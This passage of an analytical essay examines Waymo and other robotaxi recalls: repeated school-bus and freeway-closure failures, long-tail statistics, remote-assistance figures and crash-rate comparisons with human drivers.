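| Summer 2026 | 26E044 (Zoox) | Drove into heavy smoke | 105 | Software | None known |
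| Nov 2026 | 26E086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving so far | Too early to tell |
| Nov 2026 | 26E087 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | 4,488 | Software | Too early to tell |

The number of recalls is a poor measure of how faulty the cars are, because a company that files promptly will have more recalls than one that waits. According to *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026), Waymo presents its recalls as a sign that its safety process works, but the article describes a company that finds its blind spots only after something goes wrong on the road.

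Whether failures recur after a repair is more useful evidence. The pole repair has apparently held for more than two years while the fleet has grown more than sixfold, so some case-by-case fixes last. The flood recall isn't yet a fair test, because Waymo has not released a final remedy. The clearest failures are the recalls over school buses and freeway construction zones, where the cars did much the same thing again after Waymo finished a software repair.

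### School buses after the update

NHTSA began its first investigation into Waymo and school buses in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove past the whole left side of a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it very likely that other Waymo cars had already done something similar.

Waymo blamed the error on the feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been in the software for some time but caused the error only after Waymo changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The release was presumably meant to improve the cars' driving, so engineers working through odd situations can evidently introduce new failures as they go.

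On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA that this was the first known event caused by the fault, and that it knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November. It released the fix between 5 and 17 November, ahead of its normal schedule.

The filing also suggests that the repair might not be enough. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing stopped school buses. An increase implies that some cars had been passing them before the September release, for other reasons. A perfect repair of the new fault would only return the rate to its old level, and the remaining violations would need separate repairs. Waymo included other changes to how its cars behave around school buses in the same update, but it didn't describe them.

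Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided to file the recall.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update.

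The violations continued after the update, but the update may still have helped. To use invented numbers, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the number per week would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. If the cars also drove 50% more miles each week after the update, the rate per mile would have fallen by 75%.

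Only NHTSA and Waymo can replace those invented numbers with real ones, because NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public counts are partial and don't match. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Bot Mutiny found only eight citations from Austin in NHTSA's summary.

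Waymo says it has made significant improvements since then and has received no citations since March 2026. That doesn't prove there were no violations, because the event of 22 September 2025 didn't lead to a citation either, and schools were closed for part of the period. But some of Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so frequent violations would probably have been discovered. If Waymo's claim is right, the improvement took at least one more round of changes.

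The later violations may not all have had the same cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, then drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. The car's priorities, which Waymo had just fixed, don't explain the assistant's error.

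A person who stops for a school bus usually knows she is stopping because children may cross the road. She therefore stays put even if she seems to be in the bus's way, and she would hesitate if a passenger told her that the red lights didn't count. In one of the Austin cases, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo's recall fixed one cause of that mistake, but the software may have had no broader representation of the danger that would have prevented the same mistake from arising in other ways. A strict rule against moving while the lights flash could also have prevented many of these mistakes, provided the car recognised the lights.

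### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its first serious trouble with construction zones came in April 2026, when one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

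On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction, this time by driving between the cones. That brought the total to 13, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco that month when their car drove into a construction zone with police behind it. He remembered seeing signs and flashing lights, "and it sped up". The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

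In the recall that followed, Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. It didn't name the other hazards, but a lane closure tends to create some, because drivers beside the cones brake, merge and bunch up while the closed lane stays empty. If the cones are 20 metres apart, a car 5 metres long fits between them. A planner that treats cones only as small objects to avoid hitting may therefore rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road.

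A driver treats the same row of cones as a wall, just as she treats the road behind a flare as closed.

The repair covered both causes that Waymo had named. Waymo told NHTSA that the new software was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

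After three quiet months, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers's summary of the company's next recall filing. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

Accounts of the November incidents differ on the dates. The Straits Times reported that, according to a spokesman for California's DMV, three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101 on 5 November and another tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on 6 November. The filing lists three incidents on 9 November. The simplest reading is that the cars of 5 November are among the filing's eight and the three incidents of 9 November were separate. The DMV and Waymo may instead have given different dates for one event, since each account involves a group of three, but Waymo's total is 11 either way.

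The incident counts show no large improvement after the repair. The cars entered construction zones 13 times in roughly 27 weeks of freeway service before the recall, or 0.48 times a week, and entered closed lanes 11 times in the 20 weeks after they returned, or 0.55 times a week. The rate per freeway mile may not have risen, because the fleet grew by about 16% between the two recalls and Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September.

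The quiet summer was weaker evidence of a successful repair than it may have seemed. Because the cars run the same software, they tend to fail together at the same closure, so the 13 early incidents happened on only three days, or one bad day every nine weeks. If the repair had changed nothing and bad days came at random, the chance of 14 weeks without one would be about 21% (*e*^(−14/9) ≈ 0.21).

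On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A week later Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times. At the end of November the company was still working on a remedy, and the ban remained in force.

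The cars mishandled ramp signs in April, a row of cones in May, and closed lanes again in October and November. This could mean that each repair covered only the particular closures that had caused trouble, or that cones and signs are hard to detect reliably at 60 miles an hour. The published summaries of recall 26E086 don't include Waymo's account of the latest cause, which would help to decide between these explanations.

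### Teaching a car and keeping it away

Waymo's present remedy for closed freeway lanes is to stay off freeways. This works, since a car that is never on a freeway can't enter a closed lane there. But it doesn't improve the car's driving. The difference is easier to see if we split the incident rate into two parts:

incidents per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Suppose a fleet meets 500 closed lanes in every million freeway miles and mishandles one in 1,000 of them. It will average one incident every two million miles. Engineers could halve that rate by improving the cars so that they mishandle only one closure in 2,000. Staff could produce the same incident count without improving the cars, by using a list of planned roadworks to steer them away from half of the closures.

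The difference between the better-taught cars and those that relied on the list would show when a crew closed a lane that wasn't on the list. The better-taught cars would fail at one such closure in 2,000, while the others would still fail at one in 1,000. Something similar happened in Atlanta in May 2026, when a storm flooded the streets before Waymo's weather limits took effect.

Some remedies in the table combine different kinds of changes. Waymo changed both its software and its map after the pole collision, and its June remedy for construction zones included new software and better closure information. If incidents fall after a combined remedy, outsiders can't tell which part helped.

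Restrictions are as legitimate a form of safety as any other. New drivers often show good judgement by avoiding motorways and heavy rain. In Waymo's case, though, the company's staff and regulators decided that the cars weren't ready. If a fleet has few incidents because humans keep it out of difficult situations, its record is not evidence that the cars understand those situations.

The DMV appears to want more than avoidance. CBS News reported that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations before the DMV reconsiders the ban. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To be 95% confident that a car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, engineers would need it to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake, and closely similar closures would count for less.

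### The arithmetic of the long tail

Even a repair that works perfectly may do little to reduce the total number of strange errors. How much it helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are and how often cars meet each one.

Imagine two cities where robotaxis meet a surprise they can't handle ten times per million miles. In one city there are ten kinds of surprise, and the cars meet each kind once per million miles. In the other there are 10,000 kinds, and the cars meet each kind once per billion miles.

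| | Ten common kinds | 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles | 10 | 10 |
| Share removed by fixing one kind | 10% | 0.01% |
| Fixes needed to halve the rate | 5 | 5,000 |
| Kinds still unmet after 270 million miles | None | About 7,600 |

A passenger counting surprises couldn't tell the two cities apart, but an engineer could by looking at whether the surprises repeat. In the city with ten kinds of surprise, the same few problems recur, and five good repairs halve the rate. In the other city, almost every surprise is new, and almost every repair fixes something the fleet may not meet again for years.

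The bottom row uses the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo claims. Over that distance, the fleet would meet a given once-in-a-billion-miles surprise 0.27 times on average, so the chance of never having met it is *e*^(−0.27), or about 76%. Even if engineers had perfectly fixed each kind of surprise after its first appearance, the rate would have fallen only from 10 surprises per million miles to 7.6. Halving the rate would take about 690 million miles.

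Situations that are each very rare but together common are called the long tail. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that a developer who drives the cars until something fails, fixes the failure and repeats the process will make good progress while the common surprises last. If the tail is heavy, meaning that rare kinds of surprise make up a large share of the total, progress then slows and may stop short of acceptable safety. Koopman concluded that driverless cars must be able to handle new situations and also detect that they are new, so that they can stay safe despite the uncertainty.

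Real roads are probably a mixture of the two cities. Suppose half of the ten surprises per million miles come from ten common kinds and half from 10,000 rare ones. If engineers fix the common kinds first, the first ten repairs cut the rate from ten to five, but the next ten cut it by only 0.1%. Anyone who extrapolated from the early repairs would greatly overestimate later progress.

These calculations depend on what counts as one kind of surprise. Floods, wet concrete and collapsed lanes are three kinds if engineers have to fix the software for each separately, but one kind if a single change gives it a general grasp of what a road surface must do. A change that covered 1,000 of the 10,000 rare kinds would remove 10% of the surprises, as much as fixing one of the ten common kinds. A driver with common sense copes with most rare situations because she doesn't have to learn each one separately.

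Hogan is less worried about the long tail. He lists some awkward questions about police directions, such as what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. He expects robotaxis to meet and solve such problems one at a time, "just as you and I eventually figured these things out". But his own story about the traffic break doesn't fit this, since he handled his first one correctly.

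The long tail is also a poor excuse for the two failures that recurred. School buses stop on American streets every school day, and TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that construction zones are "a daily feature of American freeways". Waymo's phrase "unusual circumstances" can still be accurate, because a common situation may have rare versions. Cars that handle thousands of ordinary closures correctly could fail at one with a missing sign or a wide gap between the cones. The long tail would then include versions of familiar situations as well as exotic ones, and engineers could never fully cover a category such as "construction zone".

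### Estimating what the fleet has not met

It may seem impossible to count surprises that nobody has seen yet, but there is a simple way to estimate how much they matter. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / surprises seen so far

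Suppose each of the two imaginary cities has recorded 200 surprises and repaired none of them. In the city with ten kinds, each kind has turned up about 20 times. No kind has turned up just once, so the estimate is zero. In the city with 10,000 kinds, about 196 of the 200 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 98%, and the engineers there should expect nearly every new surprise to be of a kind they haven't seen.

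Waymo's recalls are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show how much the method depends on how we group them. If we treat the two freeway recalls as one kind, each of the other six is the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next recall will be of a new kind is six in eight, or 75%. If we also group poles with chains and gates, as fixed obstacles, four recalls remain the only ones of their kind and the estimate falls to 50%.

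Repairs also distort the estimate, because a successful repair stops a kind of failure from happening a second time and so makes the world look more varied than it is. The method works better on the company's internal logs, where engineers could count every unexpected situation the software encountered, including those that ended well, and could run old software on data from new drives.

### Growing fleets

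The number of strange incidents will grow with the fleet even if the cars get no worse. At ten incidents per million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week has 20 incidents a week, and one that drives ten million has 100. The public therefore sees more videos of them.

Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. A rise in the number of failures is therefore weak evidence about the software unless we also know how far the cars drove.

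Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to an InsideEVs headline. That is about 4.5 times the fleet it recalled in November. If each car drives as far as before, Waymo will have to cut its rate of strange incidents per mile by about 78% to keep the total from rising.

A larger fleet also encounters rare surprises sooner. A surprise that occurs once in a billion miles would turn up about every ten years at two million miles a week, and about every two years at nine million. Growth therefore brings more incidents and more chances to learn from them, but it helps only if what is learned prevents similar failures later.

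### Is the tail getting shorter?

A company could show that its long tail is shrinking by publishing a few figures for each software release:

- the number of new kinds of surprise per million miles, with the kinds defined in advance so that nobody can merge them later;
- the failures per encounter for common situations such as closed lanes and stopped school buses, including the encounters that went well;
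- the results on unusual scenes that engineers had kept out of training;
- any change in where, when and in what weather the cars drove, so that readers don't mistake avoidance for learning.

The recall filings don't regularly report any of these. In its current query, NHTSA could ask for the number of failures per school bus encounter, but the public might not see the figure, since it has already withheld the number of incidents.

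The developers still have a reasonable case, because they can repair every car in their fleets within weeks. In the school bus recall, the last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event, and no safety campaign could reach every human driver that quickly. Waymo found that first event through its own monitoring, so it doesn't always learn of its errors from the police. Some repairs have lasted, apparently including the one for poles.

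Developers can also use simulation to practise for situations their cars haven't met, as Waymo did before it took passengers onto freeways. In principle this shortens the tail faster than driving does, because engineers don't have to wait a billion miles for a rare event. But the cars that entered the construction zones had been through that preparation. Simulation covers only the variants that people or programs generate, and those evidently didn't include some closures.

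The falling crash rate is the developers' best evidence. If the tail is as long as Koopman fears, a company can't bring its rate of surprises down much by patching one kind at a time. A large fall in that rate would suggest that the software had improved in ways that carried over to new situations, unless the company had kept the cars away from difficult places.

However, the crash rate could keep falling even if the cars misunderstood as many scenes as before. Waymo's cars are good at avoiding solid objects, which protects people even when the software misreads the situation. Waymo made this argument about its cars driving past school buses, saying that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as the cars passed.

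## Remote assistance as a measure of outsourced judgement

A driverless car can avoid hitting people without understanding what they are doing, and it can ask a human for help when its software can't make sense of a scene. The argument's fourth premise is that these humans supply part of the judgement the cars lack. If so, the number of requests for help might seem a good measure of how much judgement the cars lack.

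In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their staff help the cars. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But in their letters, the companies explained how the help works.

### A request from start to finish

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because its staff don't follow a vehicle throughout its journey. They wait in a shared pool until a car contacts them.

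Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a removal van blocking its lane. The software can't determine whether the van is about to leave, so it sends a request to an available agent Waymo has certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed alone. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path round an obstacle.

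Companies differ in what they show the agent. Zoox's staff see what the software detects and its next planned action. Agents at Motional, another robotaxi developer, see feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Motional's cars also propose a plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

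The agent's answer is advice, and the software may reject it or delay acting on it. In one example from Waymo, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software still controls the car while it waits. Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the steering, brakes and accelerator from a distance, so delays in the connection matter much more. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car going 30 miles an hour would travel nearly 7 metres between capturing an image and receiving a remote driver's response to it, even if she reacted instantly.

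Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it has used this only in training. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

### What the published figures count

The most detailed figures come from Cruise. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that this was how often the cars started a remote assistance session, and that many sessions ended before a human looked at anything, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. He said the cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require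 Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about half of the company's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Only the American staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

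| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | One every 2.5 to 5 miles | Sessions started by a car, including those it resolved alone | Slashdot |
| Cruise, 2023 | 2% to 4% | Share of time that a car was getting help | Gizmodo |
| Cruise, 2023 | One for every 15 to 20 cars | Assistants per driverless car | The Truth About Cars |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70, for 3,000 cars | Agents on duty worldwide at one time, and the whole fleet | Waymo |
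| Motional, 2022 to 2026 | From about 90% to 6% | Share of remote interactions that concerned unusual static obstacles | Motional's letter |

Cruise's figures are consistent with one another. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy 30% of the time, and one with 20 cars at 4% is busy 80% of the time.

Waymo declined to give Markey a ratio of agents to cars, but its published figures of 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars work out to about 43 cars per agent. The website Human Progress takes these figures as evidence that the software handles the vast majority of situations without remote help.

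That may be true, but the ratio can't prove it. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one agent could give up to 120 an hour, or one for every 3 miles driven. So the staffing figures alone don't rule out a rate as high as Cruise's, although agents would have to work without a pause to reach it. Regulation can also set the ratio. Human Progress notes that China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars.

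California's new rules, finalised in April 2026, won't settle how much driverless cars rely on human judgement. They set training and permit standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the data companies must now report, including miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations", but requests for help are not on the list.

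An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on by itself doesn't count. The new rules don't change the utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

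### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that so many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and cars waited in the road for two minutes or more.

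SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, describes almost 1,600 stoppages, which could count the same car more than once. A count of stoppages is more plausible, because 1,500 separate cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

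A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose agents can answer 100 requests a minute. If the cars send 90 a minute, requests hardly wait. If they send 120, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour it holds 600 requests and a new one waits six minutes for an agent.

The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may need to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Some cars may have been unable to send requests for help because the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

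Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the backlog, since Waymo had too few people to answer the requests its cars were programmed to send. But the number of requests also depended on how the software interpreted the evidence. A driver who has passed three dark traffic lights and a row of dark shops infers that there is a power cut and isn't puzzled by the fourth dark light.

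Waymo's remedy suggests that its cars were not making this inference well enough. The company sent the whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was smaller. It also changed its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training, and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

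At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges. A state law gave companies until July to set up a hotline that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant can also make a car's decision worse, as one did in Austin in January 2026. An empty Waymo met a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings.

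Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, the vehicle behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo allows only staff in the Philippines to work with a foreign licence. The stop arms were out until after the car had passed, so an image a fraction of a second old would still have shown them. The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer, and Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

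The office also asks why the car followed unsafe advice when the companies claim their software would reject it. The software can check a suggested path for cyclists and other obstacles, but it can't easily check a remote assistant's answer about something it couldn't judge confidently itself. In Austin the path may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car.

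It could still have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are on at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

It is therefore reasonable to believe the agent. But if passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, even a 2% chance that the bus is active justifies waiting.

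This incident is poor evidence that remote staff supply common sense that the cars lack. The Waymo stopped when several drivers didn't, and it sent a sensible question to remote staff. The software may have been unable to recognise a very clear signal with confidence, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. Written rules for inferring the state of the road from other drivers' behaviour, like those Kimbrell and colleagues tested, might have made matters worse, since four vehicles had just passed the bus.

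### Equal ability, ten times the requests

Markey's report treats frequent remote assistance as a sign that the cars still rely heavily on humans, but 4brad's *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that the frequency of Cruise's requests wasn't about safety. The rate alone can't show which view is right, because it depends on the confidence threshold above which the software acts alone.

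Imagine two robotaxi fleets with identical software, except for that threshold. Each fleet meets 1,000 puzzling scenes in 1,000 miles. In each scene the software picks an action and estimates how likely it is to be right. (The numbers are invented.)

| Software's confidence | Scenes | Errors if the car acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% to 99% | 90 | 9 |
| Above 99% | 900 | 1 |

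The bold fleet sends a request for help when its confidence is below 80%, which comes to 10 requests, or one every 100 miles. The cautious fleet sends one when its confidence is below 99%, which comes to 100 requests, or one every 10 miles. Both fleets would make 13 errors without help, so their ability is the same.

If the staff always answer correctly, the bold fleet makes 10 errors and the cautious fleet makes one. Ranking the fleets by how rarely they request help would still put the bold fleet first.

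Asking for help more often can also increase errors. If staff get 2% of their answers wrong, the cautious fleet makes about three errors, two of them caused by the staff. If it also asked about the 900 scenes where it is almost certain, it would make about 20, more than it would make with no help. The software should ask only when the human is more likely than it is to be right, so it needs accurate estimates of its own reliability and the staff's.

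A request for remote assistance can therefore come from missing common sense, from a cautious threshold for requesting help, or from software that correctly detects a situation it can't handle. The threshold also depends on cost. According to Teslarati, Vogt wrote that Cruise's rate of remote assistance was already so low that reducing it further would save little money.

Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" its requests per mile. That may be true, but the company has published no rate that would let outsiders check it, and requests would also fall if the cars were set to request help less readily. The update after the power cut probably reduced requests at dark traffic lights by giving the cars better information, but it may not have improved their judgement at other unusual junctions.

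A low rate can also hide cases in which a car should have requested help. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the Zoox that drove into heavy smoke in June 2026 got remote guidance only once it was inside the fire scene. Software that doesn't detect a problem has no trigger for requesting help. Other cars do request help but act too soon, like the Cruise car that had begun dragging a pedestrian before help connected. In the example, an overconfident fleet that wrongly rated the 90 middling scenes above 99% would send as few requests as the bold fleet.

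### What to count instead

It would be more useful to know what the cars request help with. Requests for help working out what a police officer wants might tell us a lot about how well the software understands the road, but we learn nothing about that from requests to check whether the cabin is clean.

Motional's figures help partly, because they separate requests by subject. If requests about other subjects had stayed at 100 a month while the share about static obstacles fell from 90% to 6%, the total would have dropped from 1,000 a month to about 106. But the share would also fall if requests about obstacles stayed constant and all other requests rose sharply. To distinguish these cases, companies would have to publish the number of requests of each kind, along with the miles driven.

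Companies could also report how often staff overrule the car. When a car proposes a plan, as Motional's cars do, the agent's decision to approve or replace it shows whether she added anything. If agents approve 98 plans in 100, most of the requests were precautions, but if they replace 40, they are supplying a good deal of judgement. Agents may approve plans out of habit, so some should answer before they see the car's plan, and a second person should check a sample of the answers. Waymo already logs every interaction and measures whether its agents' answers are correct, but it hasn't published the results.

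How the cars behave when remote staff don't answer would show how much they depend on those answers. Aurora says its lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request went unanswered, and Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with staff. But in the power cut, many Waymos waited in the road for late answers. A company could withhold answers in simulation and count how many cars continue correctly, how many pull over safely, and how many stay stopped in the lane.

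California's immobilisation reports will cover some of the failures on real roads. For each one, the company has to report how long the car stood still, what staff tried before somebody moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle.

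## Low crash rates and rare strange failures

Crash rates leave out stalled robotaxis and most other strange failures, but they are the best evidence in the cars' favour, and that evidence is strong.

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crashes with the number expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

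| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Most of these counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals come from a standard formula for rare events. The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact, so they don't cover mistakes in the comparison.

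The biggest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers. Eric Teoh, who led an outside study of the cars, said they "have never run off the road into trees", according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

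### Building the human benchmark

To compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers, the company's researchers have to count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. They start with police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the cars operate, and leave out freeways. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

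They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

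The remaining adjustment is for crashes that human drivers don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 (1,024 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the correction can't have inflated those reductions.

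Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but such drivers have no known crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

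### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. Kusano and colleagues published comparisons covering 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025, both in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Other specialists examined the method during peer review, but that doesn't mean they collected the data again.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were only slightly smaller compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

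The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

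The "reasonable person" standard is subjective but unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate, they would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss nearly 140 to account for the difference. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

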